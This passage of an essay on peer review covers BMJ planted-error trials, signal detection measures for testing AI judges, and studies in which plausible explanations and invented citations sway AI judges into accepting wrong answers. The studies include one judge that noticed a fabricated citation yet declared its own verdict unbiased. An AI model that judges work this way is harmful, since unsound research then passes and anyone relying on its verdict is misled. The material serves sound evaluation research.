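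Reviewers who did not know the authors' names commented on an average of 1.7 of the eight weaknesses if they had to sign their reviews and 2.1 if they did not. Those who knew the names averaged 1.8 and 1.9. None of these differences was statistically significant. One group received the paper in the journal's usual way, without knowing that it was part of a study, and did no better or worse than the others, so the artificial setting probably does not explain the low counts. *Peer review*, an editorial by the journal's editor (Smith, 1997), reports that nobody found more than five of the weaknesses and that 16% of reviewers found none.

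Hiding the names may have affected the verdicts, though. The odds that a reviewer recommended rejection were half as high when the names were hidden (95% interval for the odds ratio 0.3 to 1.0). For example, if 60% of reviewers who knew the names recommended rejection, about 43% of those who didn't know them would. This result is tentative because the interval just reaches 1.0, which would mean no effect. If the effect is real, hiding the names made reviewers less likely to reject a bad paper, even though both groups found about as many weaknesses.

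### Three papers with nine major errors each

The *BMJ* then ran a larger trial to test whether training would help. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials about ways of organising clinical work. They also removed the authors' names and changed the titles. All the reviewers assessed one paper at the start. One group then attended a full day of training, another received a self-taught package with much the same material, and a control group got nothing. Reviewers assessed the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

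*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) is a later analysis of which errors the 607 reviewers found. On average they reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. These averages probably slightly overstate how many errors an ordinary reviewer finds. The second and third include reviewers who had been trained, and the control group found only 2.13 (24%) in the second paper. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had also found fewer errors in it than those who continued (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages come from a somewhat better set of reviewers.

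In all three papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable. If doctors can steer healthier patients towards the new treatment, those patients will do better even if the treatment is useless. Anyone who has learned to appraise trials knows to look for biased randomisation, and the evidence is in the methods section. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors concerning the context of the study. One plausible reason is that a reviewer needs some knowledge of the surrounding research, beyond what the methods section provides, to see that a paper has misjudged its place in it.

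Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If each reviewer had a 29% chance of finding any given error, three reviewers working separately would together find about 64% of the errors. But that assumes all the errors are equally easy to spot. In practice, three reviewers will often report the same obvious error and all miss the same obscure one, so the real figure would be lower.

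### What training changed, and for how long

On the second paper, reviewers with the self-taught package found an average of 3.14 major errors and those who had attended the training day found 2.96, compared with 2.13 in the control group. Training therefore helped reviewers find up to one more of the nine errors. On the third paper the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the differences were no longer significant after adjustment for how well each group had done at the start, partly because the control group had improved. Editors also rated the overall quality of the reviews on a five-point scale. On the second paper, the self-taught group scored 0.29 points higher than the control group, less than the 0.4 points that the researchers had decided beforehand would matter to an editor.

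About four in five of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve. Smith, who took part in the trial, notes in a later article, *Peer review* (2006), that most of them had been reviewing for a long time and that training might help beginners more. Cochrane, which pools medical and related research, similarly concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

Training changed reviewers' verdicts more than it improved their error detection, and the effect lasted longer. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 84% of those who attended the training day and 76% of the control group. On the third paper, the self-taught group still recommended rejection more often than the control group (91% to 74%), even though its advantage in finding errors had mostly gone. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right verdict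 for papers this poor.

### Did reviewers stop once they had found enough?

Error counts may be low because a busy reviewer who finds a fatal flaw sees no point in listing the other errors. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford who had reviewed the *BMJ*'s paper with eight errors, made this objection in a letter published in Times Higher Education's *Peer review not yet sunk* (2015). She recalled telling the editors that the paper had a number of fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three of them and offered to take a closer look if the editors wanted fuller comments for the authors, but they never asked. Greenhalgh was sure that many other reviewers had done the same, and she accused the journal of treating review as a technical task of spotting errors rather than a matter of judgement.

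Her objection is a good one, and Schroter and colleagues had conceded something like it in their trial. They argued that stopping early would have affected all three groups about equally. That would keep the comparison between trained and untrained reviewers fair, but the averages could still be too low. If the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed far more errors than they wrote down, an average of 2.58 out of nine is a poor measure of how many reviewers can find.

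Still, stopping early can't explain why reviewers who did not recommend rejection found so few errors, because someone who stops reading when a paper is beyond saving will recommend rejection. In the *BMJ* training trial, reviewers who did not reject found fewer errors than those who did. Schroter and colleagues' later analysis found that fewer than 40% of them reported the biased randomisation, compared with over 60% of those who rejected. The pattern was the same for the migraine manuscript. Reviewers who asked for revisions had good reason to give the authors a full list of errors, because any they left out might be published, but they reported under a third of the major ones. Nor does stopping early explain why 16% of reviewers in Godlee's trial reported no weaknesses.

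It is harder to tell how many errors the reviewers who rejected the migraine manuscript noticed but didn't list. If all 117 of them had noticed every major error, the average share of major errors found by all reviewers would be about 70% instead of 34%. That assumption is implausible, but the gap between the two figures shows how far a count of reported errors could fall short of the number noticed.

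One way to narrow the gap is to ask people to look only for errors. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, gave 260 readers a published study of stem-cell treatment for heart failure and asked them to check its tables and figures for discrepancies, meaning statements that could not both be true. The study had passed peer review with at least 39 discrepancies, none of them planted. For example, one table reported a fall from 1,546 to 1,539 millilitres a minute as a change of -29.3 instead of -7. The study also recorded patients attending follow-up appointments after they had died.

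The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of the readers found none. They did not have to give a verdict, so they could not have stopped looking because they had already decided to reject the paper. One reader found 26, which shows that a patient enough reader could find many of them.

This study is good evidence that people overlook many errors, but its detection rate doesn't carry over to journal reviewers. Half the readers were medical students, and the typical reader spent 20 minutes on the task. Only 30% later described searching both of the main tables for discrepancies, and many had turned to comparing the treatments or interpreting the results. Readers who had published research and spent at least the typical amount of time still found only 11.5% of the errors. An arithmetic slip in a table is also easier to overlook, and often less important, than a lack of proper randomisation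 in a trial.

Stopping early probably explains some of the shortfall among reviewers who rejected the paper, but little of it among those who didn't. The trials don't show how many errors the same reviewers could find if the editor took up an offer like Greenhalgh's.

### Why a count of errors is not a verdict

The number of errors a reviewer finds doesn't show whether they reached the right verdict, because errors differ in how much they matter and a single serious one can invalidate a conclusion. If a paper should be rejected for biased randomisation, a reviewer who reports only that fault and recommends rejection is right, but scores a fifth as high on error detection as one who lists five small faults and asks for minor revisions. A reviewer who finds many faults still has to decide whether they are fatal or the authors can fix them.

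Reviewers could miss two thirds of the errors and still reject most of the papers because each paper had nine major errors, any of which could give a reviewer a reason to reject it. If reviewers had a 29% chance of spotting each error, independently of the others, about 95% of them would find at least one. If the paper contained only one major error, 29% would find it. The single-error case seems closer to what should worry an editor, which is a paper that is competent except for one mistake that undoes its conclusion. Schroter and colleagues acknowledged that the *BMJ* would not usually send its reviewers papers as poor as the ones they used. The rejection rates in these trials therefore probably overstate how well human reviewers protect a journal against a good-looking paper with a single decisive flaw.

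The number of errors a reviewer finds matters more when someone will act on the list. If an editor asks for revisions and the authors fix the three errors in a typical report, the revised paper still has six major errors, and it gains credibility from having been reviewed. Rejection doesn't fully solve this, because the authors can submit the paper to another journal with the unlisted errors still in it.

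Comparisons between people and AI reviewers should measure both how many planted errors each reviewer mentions and whether the reviewer correctly judges the paper's conclusion. A model doesn't have to fit reviewing around other work, and Fichtl and colleagues found much longer lists of concerns in GPT-5's reviews, which suggests that it keeps listing problems long after a person would stop. It could therefore mention more of the planted errors without being any better at judging the conclusion. The human count isn't a fixed standard either, because in the orthopaedic trial summarised by EASE it depended on whether the paper reported a positive result.

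Every test paper in these trials deserved rejection, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have reached the right verdict every time. The self-taught group kept rejecting more papers than the control group after its advantage in finding errors had faded. Its members may have become better at judging which papers were unsound, or they may just have become stricter. The researchers could have found out by sending some reviewers the original papers, without the errors, and counting how many they rejected.

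## How to measure whether a judge is fooled

Unlike the *BMJ* trials, a test of an AI judge needs sound reports as well as unsound ones. It also has to vary how welcome the conclusion is and how polished the writing is, without changing whether the report is sound.

Psychologists have long used a simpler version of this design to study reasoning. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes an influential experiment by Evans and colleagues (1983), who asked people whether short arguments were logically valid. Both the valid and the invalid arguments included some with believable conclusions ("some addictive things are not cigarettes") and some with unbelievable ones ("some cigarettes are not addictive"). When the conclusion was unbelievable, people accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. When it was believable,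 they accepted 92% of both. Without the valid arguments, the experiment could not have shown whether believable conclusions stopped people from noticing bad logic or just made them say yes more often.

### Eight versions of the tutoring report

A researcher can use the same design to test a judge on the tutoring report, adding presentation as a third feature. The test should keep only one of the report's two flaws, because otherwise a rejection would not show which flaw the judge had noticed. For example, the researcher could remove the misreported review and keep the weak result.

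| | Concludes that tutoring raised scores | Concludes that tutoring lowered scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Gain of 2 points, interval 1 to 3 | Loss of 2 points, interval -3 to -1 |
| Unsound | Gain of 2 points, interval -1 to 5 | Loss of 2 points, interval -5 to 1 |

Each of these four reports has a plain and a polished version, which makes eight.

The average difference is 2 points throughout, because a bigger effect might impress the judge whether or not the data supported it. The width of the interval changes, and the number of pupils has to change with it, because an interval a third as wide takes about nine times as many pupils. If the number of pupils stayed the same, a careful judge could rightly object that the interval does not fit the sample.

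The polished version has fluent prose, tidy headings and some accurate references on background matters, such as how the test is scored. The plain version has clumsy sentences and no such references. Both must state the conclusion equally firmly. If the plain version said only that tutoring "may have" raised scores, its claim would be weaker and closer to what the wide interval supports. A confident tone is therefore the hardest part of polish to test, because the researcher can make the surrounding text more assertive but not the conclusion.

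The question put to the judge matters as well. A judge asked whether tutoring works may quite properly draw on everything it knows about tutoring. To test whether it goes easy on agreeable reports, the researcher should ask whether the evidence in this report supports the report's conclusion. (Evans and colleagues likewise asked about validity, not truth.)

One report can't show how often a judge is fooled, so the test needs many reports on different topics, each in eight versions. AI judges are easier to test this way than people because a model can assess all eight versions in separate conversations without remembering the others, whereas Mahoney had to send each version to different referees. The model's verdict may still change from one run to the next, so it should assess each version several times.

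### What does the judge already believe?

A researcher can ask the model directly, in conversations separate from the test, how likely it is that a tutoring programme of this kind raised scores. The researcher can also ask how likely it is to have lowered them, and vary the wording in other ways, in case the model tends to agree with whatever the question suggests. Or the researcher can show the model only the methods and ask it to predict the result, much as Masnick and Zimmerman did with people. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the direct approach with judges that assess answers about images, asking each judge the same questions so they knew how many it could answer on its own.

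The answers determine which conclusions count as congenial for that model. A researcher should include topics on which the model expects harm or no effect, as well as topics like tutoring on which it probably expects a benefit. If every congenial report found a benefit, the researcher couldn't tell whether the model preferred findings it already believed or positive findings in general. Models could plausibly prefer positive findings. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that AI reviewers trained on a literature that favours positive results may be worse at identifying flawed work, though it offers this as an idea to test.

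Including topics on which the model is undecided also shows whether it is lenient with conclusions it expects, harsh on those it doesn't, or both. Mahoney's groups were too small to settle this.

Researchers can more easily test whether a judge is swayed by what the user seems to want, because the report stays the same and so no accidental change to it can explain a different verdict. They add a sentence to the prompt saying that the school district hopes to expand the programme in one version, and to cancel it in the other.

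### Checking that an edit changed only one thing

Edits often change more than intended. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) required each edit to damage the edited paper's soundness, change as little else as possible and remain plausible, and required the edits as a whole to be varied. A language model made the edits, and three researchers checked a sample. They judged that 90.2% of the sampled edits damaged soundness and 79.4% were minimal, so about one in five changed more than it should have.

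The checkers also often disagreed about whether an edit had damaged soundness. Their agreement was 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The tutoring report mostly avoids this problem, because anyone can see whether an interval includes zero. Subtler flaws, such as a slightly overstated finding, need several checkers and a rule for discarding edits they disagree on.

Checkers should ideally see one version at a time, without knowing what the researcher changed, and rate its soundness, its fluency and how surprising its conclusion is. An edit meant to add polish should raise only the fluency rating. Simple text measures, such as reading level and variety of vocabulary, can help. Cai and colleagues compared the explanations they had added to answers on both measures, and had people rate a sample without knowing which kind of explanation they were reading.

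Even a harmless edit can change a model's verdict. Dycke and Gurevych therefore tested whether their damaging edits had a larger effect than harmless ones, such as switching between British and American spelling. They also ran an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score. Their method detected the difference, so it can identify at least a reviewer that consistently responds to flaws. Anyone who reports that a judge ignores errors should run a check like this first.

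### From two rates to d' and c

The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of unsound reports that the judge rejects. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of sound reports that it rejects. A good judge has a high CRR and a low FRR. Neither rate means much alone, because any judge can raise its CRR by rejecting more reports, whether or not they are sound.

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions based on imperfect evidence, combines the two rates in a more useful way. Imagine that each report makes an impression of a certain strength on the judge, and that the judge accepts any report whose impression exceeds a cut-off. Sound reports make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. Discriminability (d') is the distance between the two averages. The criterion (c) is how far the cut-off lies above the point halfway between them, so a lower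 value means that the judge accepts more readily. The formulas are:

d' = z(CRR) - z(FRR)

c = ½[z(CRR) + z(FRR)]

The function z turns a share into the point on a bell curve that has that share of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the average. Half the area lies below the average, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the average, so z(0.84) is about 1. By symmetry, z(0.16) is about -1.

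Suppose a judge rejects 70% of unsound reports and 20% of sound ones. Its cut-off is then 0.524 standard deviations above the average unsound report, since z(0.70) = 0.524, and 0.842 below the average sound one, since z(0.20) = -0.842. The distance between the two averages, d', is therefore 0.524 + 0.842 = 1.37. The criterion is (0.524 - 0.842) / 2 = -0.16, so the cut-off is slightly on the lenient side of the midpoint.

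*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is a standard guide to these calculations. Textbooks usually write the formulas with acceptance rates, which gives the same values. Cai and colleagues apply the versions above to AI judges.

### A judge that lowers its bar

Suppose those rates, 70% and 20%, are for reports with uncongenial conclusions. The judge also assesses 100 unsound and 100 sound reports with congenial conclusions, and rejects 50 of the unsound ones and 8 of the sound ones.

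| | Uncongenial | Congenial |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound reports rejected (CRR) | 70% | 50% |
| Sound reports rejected (FRR) | 20% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 71% |
| d' | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| c | -0.16 | -0.70 |
| Unsound share of accepted work, if 30% of submissions are unsound | 13.8% | 18.9% |

The judge distinguishes sound from unsound reports about equally well in both columns, but its threshold for accepting congenial reports is much lower. Accuracy is only four points lower on congenial reports because 12 fewer mistakes on sound reports partly offset 20 more on unsound ones.

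The effect on the number of unsound reports accepted is larger. Of 1,000 reports with uncongenial conclusions, 300 of them unsound, the judge would accept 90 unsound reports and 560 sound ones. Of 1,000 reports with congenial conclusions and the same mix, it would accept 150 unsound and 644 sound. The judge would accept two thirds more unsound reports, yet with this mix its accuracy would rise from 77% to about 79%. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the judge does better with congenial conclusions.

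In this test, congenial reports are no more likely to be sound than uncongenial ones, so there is no reason to apply the lower bar only to them. An editor might still prefer the lower bar, since it lets in 84 more sound reports along with 60 more unsound ones.

Subtracting one rate from the other is also misleading. The gap between CRR and FRR is 50 points for uncongenial reports and 42 for congenial ones, which looks like a loss of discriminability, even though d' is slightly higher for congenial reports. Researchers on reasoning relied on comparisons like this for decades. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants using signal detection theory, and found that believable conclusions did not generally make people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. But in the experiment by Evans and colleagues, d' was 0 for believable conclusions and about 1.3 for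 unbelievable ones, and Trippas and colleagues found that the effect of believability depended partly on people's reasoning ability. So a researcher testing an AI judge has to measure both d' and c, because both may change.

Cai and colleagues describe how two other common measures fail. One is the share of a judge's rejections that are correct. A judge that rejects two reports, both unsound, scores 100% even if it accepts every other unsound report. The other is the share of correct rejections that an edit turns into acceptances. This share is 50% whether a judge drops from 80 correct rejections to 40 or from 4 to 2, though the first drop is twenty times as large.

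### How much to trust the two numbers

With 100 reports in each group, the drop in c in the example is fairly secure, with a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.83. The interval for the change in d' runs from a fall of 0.54 to a rise of 0.62, so the judge could have become a good deal worse at telling the reports apart without the test showing it. Narrowing that interval to about 0.2 either way would take more than 800 reports in each group. A study of 50 papers that finds no change in d' is therefore only weak evidence that d' stayed the same. These figures treat the groups as unrelated, and matched versions of the same reports should give somewhat narrower intervals.

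If the judge rejects every unsound report or no sound ones, z becomes infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding a small constant, such as half a report, to each count. The result then depends partly on the constant, so including harder cases is better.

The formulas also assume that the judge's impressions of sound and unsound reports are equally spread out. Trippas and colleagues found that this assumption worked well enough for people judging logical arguments, but it may not hold for AI judges. When a judge gives scores from 1 to 10, a researcher can test the assumption by calculating d' at several pass marks. If it holds, the results should be about the same.

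A fall in c does not prove that the judge deliberately relaxed its standard. Witt, Taylor and colleagues illustrate this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards. They simulated observers who called a line long whenever it looked longer than 6 centimetres. The tails changed how long the lines looked but not the 6-centimetre cut-off, yet the illusion changed c and not d'. Congenial or polished reports might similarly look stronger to a judge whose cut-off has not moved. The judge accepts the same unsound reports either way, but the researcher should describe the result as greater readiness to accept, without claiming to know the cause.

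When the test also varies polish, the researcher calculates d' and c separately for each of the four combinations of congeniality and presentation, because averages can obscure the most worrying result. If polish lowered c by 0.6 for congenial conclusions and not at all for uncongenial ones, the average effect would be 0.3, half the effect on the reports most likely to mislead people.

### Planted errors, retractions and errors confirmed by experts

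All these calculations require knowing which reports are unsound. The surest way to know is to plant the errors. The researcher then knows where each error is, can choose its type and severity, and can use the original report as a matched sound version.

But a planted error often leaves traces that a natural one would not. In one paper, Zubeldia and colleagues changed the number of dwarf galaxies studied to 140 in the abstract but left it as 14 in the body. Authors who had really miscounted might have written 140 throughout. A judge can catch the planted version by comparing two passages, but might need the underlying data to catch the natural one. A paper with a planted error can also be harder to reject than one with a natural error, because an author who makes one serious mistake may well make others, which would give the judge more chances to reject the paper.

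Dycke and Gurevych accept that their planted errors probably differ from natural ones. They argue that a reviewer that fails on their edited papers will also fail on real ones, and that a reviewer that succeeds on the edited papers might still fail on real ones. The second claim is right, but the first seems too strong, because real unsound papers may contain more signs of trouble than a single careful edit leaves.

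Retracted and corrected papers contain errors that nobody planted. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, used them to build SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 known errors. They began with authors' comments on withdrawn papers and readers' comments on PubPeer, a website where people discuss problems in published research. More than 27,000 of these comments pointed to a specific place in a paper. The researchers then kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that a reader could see from the paper alone, in papers from 2024 or later.

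This makes the remaining errors unusually trustworthy but also atypical, because somebody noticed each one and the authors admitted it. Few are misreported sources, since checking one means opening another paper. Faulty equations and proofs account for 37 of the errors and duplicated images for 27, while only two concern the design of an experiment. Not every paper in SPOT is unsound, since authors dealt with 59 of the errors by publishing a correction. A judge could miss a duplicated image and still be right that the paper's main conclusion holds.

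The versions of a paper before and after correction form a natural matched pair. Authors may change other things at the same time, so these pairs need the same checks as pairs made by editing.

A third approach is to look for errors in published papers and have experts confirm them. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from leading AI venues. Experts examined all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263. These mistakes are natural and need not have led to a retraction. But the list includes only mistakes the checker found, so it can't show how many it missed. To estimate that, the researchers planted errors, and the checker found 60% of them.

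Bianchi and colleagues' results also make it harder to choose sound papers for comparison. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Most were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that the checker flagged as possibly affecting how readers interpret or use the work. Even allowing for false alarms, published papers are rarely free of mistakes. A test of a judge therefore has to define a sound paper as one whose conclusion is supported, and someone has to check each paper's conclusion.

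If nobody checks that the reports labelled sound are actually sound, the judge looks worse than it is. In the example, the judge rejected 8% of sound congenial reports and 50% of unsound ones. If one in ten of the reports labelled sound were unsound, the measured FRR would be 12.2%, and d' would fall from 1.41 to 1.17.

Planted errors are best for measuring the effects of polish and of conclusions the judge finds agreeable, because everything else can be kept the same between the papers being compared. Natural errors are better for estimating how many unsound papers a judge would catch in practice.

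### Common mistakes in testing AI judges

The most common flaw in these tests is that they leave out sound papers. Zubeldia and colleagues list 11 earlier AI review systems and benchmarks, and count only Dycke and Gurevych's as fully testing for false alarms on papers without planted errors. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested Google's tool on 29 errors in mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT. The tool found 89.7% of them, compared with 55.2% for a single request to the same model. The test included no sound papers, so it did not measure how often the tool objects to a correct proof. The developers say that such false objections were among the problems authors reported most often when an earlier version reviewed their papers.

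Another mistake is to count comments instead of verdicts, which rewards long lists. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of including a critical error. Someone would have to read about 100 issues from ten runs to find perhaps one critical error. If the tool gives no verdict, the researcher needs to decide in advance how to turn its comments into one. For instance, the researcher might count a review as a rejection only if one of its comments is that the results do not support the main conclusion.

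False alarms are hard to count because a comment can be correct without being on the researcher's list. Son and colleagues counted every reported error that was not on their list as a false alarm, and even the best model's reports were right only 6.1% of the time. They argue from case studies that the models were very unlikely to have found real errors missing from the list. Bianchi and colleagues' findings make that harder to accept, at least for AI papers. If a model had correctly reported five errors in a paper with one listed error, Son and colleagues would have counted at least four of them as false alarms. The two studies used different models and covered different fields, so the counting method probably explains only part of the gap between 6.1% and the 83.2% that Bianchi and colleagues' experts confirmed.

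Many studies use a second model to decide whether a review has found the known error, and how strictly that model grades can change the result. Son and colleagues required the review to give the right location, and used GPT-4.1 to check that the description matched. By this standard, the best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors in SPOT. Jayaram and colleagues' grader accepted any logically equivalent description, and they warn that their figures are therefore not comparable with the original ones. They also tested only equation and proof errors, which o3 had been much better at finding in the original study, where it found 62.6% of them at least once in four attempts. The rise from 21.1% to Jayaram and colleagues' 55.2% for a single request therefore reflects easier grading and a different mix of errors as well as better models.

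A human should check a sample of the grader's decisions. Zubeldia and colleagues did this for one paper, comparing one person's decisions with those of a panel of three models. They agreed on 127 of 132 decisions, and in all five disagreements the panel had credited a reviewer with finding an error when the person had not. The measured detection rate was 34.8% using the panel's decisions and 31.1% using the person's. Models agreed much less with one another about which comments were false alarms, so the false-alarm figures deserve more caution. The eight versions of the tutoring report need no grader, because the researcher knows which are unsound and the judge only accepts or rejects them.

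Test papers may also be in the judge's training data. A judge trained on a retraction notice can reject the paper without finding the error, and one trained on the original text can spot a planted change. Son and colleagues used only papers from 2024 onwards to reduce this risk, but that protection weakens as developers train models on more recent text. Zubeldia and colleagues chose preprints posted after the knowledge cut-off of every model they used. Researchers should also block web searches that could turn up the original paper or its retraction. Invented reports avoid the problem if researchers keep them off the internet.

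Finally, the prompt can reveal that a report contains an error. Son and colleagues asked models to list every error in a paper, which is a reasonable way to measure how many they can find but does not show whether a model asked for an ordinary review would have noticed any. Zubeldia and colleagues found that changing only the prompt moved some models' detection rates by tens of percentage points. A judge told to expect errors may also reject more sound work, which raises both CRR and FRR without making the judge better at telling flawed work from sound work. The test should give the judge the same instructions it will have in practice, for both flawed and sound reports.

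## How fluency, citations and explanations move AI judges

Cai and colleagues applied this kind of test to explanations. In their benchmark, JUPE (October 2026), AI judges assess answers to questions about images, such as which country comes second from bottom on a chart. The judge sees the image, the question and a proposed answer, but no reference answer, and picks one of four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Only the explanation attached to the proposed answer changes.

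### What a plausible explanation does

The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. It also wrote the explanations, most of which are 80 to 100 words long. Some are plain justifications written after the answer, some are the reasoning the model wrote while producing the answer, and others are rewrites of that reasoning, each using one of 41 persuasion techniques.

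The 14 judges were six proprietary models from Google and OpenAI and eight open-weight ones, all released in 2025 or 2026. The table gives their averages, with controls in the last two rows.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected (CRR) | Right answers rejected (FRR) | Change in d' | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | +0.04 | -0.39 |
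| Reasoning written with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% | +0.09 | -0.45 |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% | +0.06 | -0.39 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.05 | +0.95 |

A plain justification lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and the model's own reasoning lowered it by 13.8. Accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because the judges also rejected fewer right answers. They behaved much like the invented judge that lowers its bar for congenial reports. The drop in c, the judges' threshold for accepting an answer, is clear. The change in d', their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, could be anything from a modest loss to a modest gain (for plain justifications, the 95% interval is -0.16 to +0.26).

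Deliberate persuasion worked no better than plain justification. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each explanation contained, and across the 41 techniques their ratings did not correlate with the size of the effect. A developer therefore can't protect a judge just by filtering out persuasive rhetoric.

Explanations also changed verdicts that were not close calls. When wrong answers came with a plausible explanation, a judge accepted 36% to 39% of those it had labelled "definitely incorrect" without one.

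The controls suggest that explanations made the judges more lenient by supporting the particular answer, not merely by being present. Empty explanations, which talked about examining the image carefully but mentioned nothing in it, made the judges slightly stricter. Mismatched explanations, which gave the reasoning for a different question from the same field, made them reject more than half of the right answers. The judges had been asked only whether the answer was correct, but they seem to have marked answers down for coming with a bad argument.

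### Hard questions, resistant judges and remedies

The judges answered only 52% of these questions correctly on their own, and a judge that can't read a medical scan may reasonably defer to someone who apparently can. Cai and colleagues therefore added 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93% of these themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation and 77% when there was a persuasive one. This drop was about half as large as on the main set, so not knowing the answer seems to explain part of the effect. It doesn't explain all of it, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly and still rejected 6 percentage points fewer wrong answers when they came with an explanation.

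Two judges did not lower their threshold for accepting answers on the main set. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without explanations and 63.5% to 67.7% with them, and its threshold moved by the same small amount whether the explanation was plausible or empty. It was also the best of the 14 judges at rejecting wrong answers that came with explanations. One possible reason is that it could reason slightly more. Every judge ran at the lowest reasoning level its provider offered, and Gemini's lowest level was higher than the others'. GPT-5.6 Luna is a less convincing exception. It got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it saw explanations, but even empty explanations helped, and it did lower its threshold on a second set of images.

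The correct rejection rate of open-weight judges fell by about 20 points on average. It fell by between 4 and 13 points for four of the six proprietary judges, and the other two are the exceptions above. So the better models were generally harder to sway, though GPT-5.4's rate still fell by 8 points when it was given a plain justification.

The researchers also tested adding a single sentence to the prompt, using ten of the judges and persuasive explanations. Telling judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised the rejection of wrong answers by a quarter, and telling them to work out an answer first raised it by 13%, both relative to a low starting rate. Warnings that the explanation might be biasing or persuasive did less. The effects also varied widely between models. With the conservative instruction, Gemma 3-12B improved by 22.7 points, while InternVL3.5-8B got worse by one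 point. The test of the instruction to solve the problem first was weak, because the judges had to reply with a single letter and had little or no hidden reasoning in which to work out an answer.

### From images to long texts

Some features of JUPE suggest that the effect would be smaller on a written report. JUPE's judges weigh an explanation against a picture, and models may read text more reliably than pictures. A report also contains much of the evidence against its own conclusion. A judge can find the interval that includes zero by reading the tutoring report closely, but it can catch a confident misreading of a chart only by going back to the chart. AI reviewers also usually reason at more length than JUPE's judges did.

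Other features suggest that the effect could be larger. When Cai and colleagues merged the answer and its explanation into one response, as a report does, the boost to wrong answers' ratings grew from about 14% of the rating scale to between 20% and 23%. Asking the judges to reason before giving a verdict did not remove the effect. A judge that never opens a cited source has only the author's account of it, so it is worse off than a judge with a blurry picture.

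Explanations probably make judges more lenient toward prose, as they did toward answers about images. But the 12.7-point figure comes from short answers about images and judges that barely reasoned, so it shouldn't be used to predict how many unsound papers a reviewer would pass.

### Invented citations

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested text-only judgements, in which the judge picks the better of two answers. For 500 questions that invite common misconceptions, a model added invented citations, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, about as often as a coin would. (Gemma 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 date from 2026, gpt-oss-120b from 2025.)

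Other kinds of polish had much less influence. In a second test, the wrong answer was assertive and the right one hesitant, and the same judges were correct 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% of the time. In a third, which used maths problems, the wrong solution was professionally formatted and the right one was plain text, and the judges scored between 91% and 98%. The assertiveness test drew on the same collection of questions as the citation test, so its scores show roughly how well the judges could do on such questions. The citations and jargon therefore probably contributed much more to Gemma 4's fall from about 93% to 51% than any difficulty with the questions did.

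Warning the judge about fake authority before it chose raised Claude's accuracy to 90.6% and Gemma's to 74.8%. Asking the judge to review its first verdict for bias and then decide again helped less, raising accuracy to 84.4% for Claude and 65.6% for Gemma. The warning fixed 62 of Claude's 106 original mistakes, and the review fixed 28. In a typical failure of the review, the judge recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still declared its verdict unbiased on the grounds that the answer was relevant to the question.

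The warning described the exact problem, which a developer may not be able to identify in advance. When Claude was asked only about "any systematic bias" on the second look, its accuracy rose by just 2 points. The test always attached the citation to the wrong answer, so a judge that distrusted every citation would have scored 100%. Part of the improvement could therefore come from blanket suspicion of citations, which would hurt authors who cite real sources.

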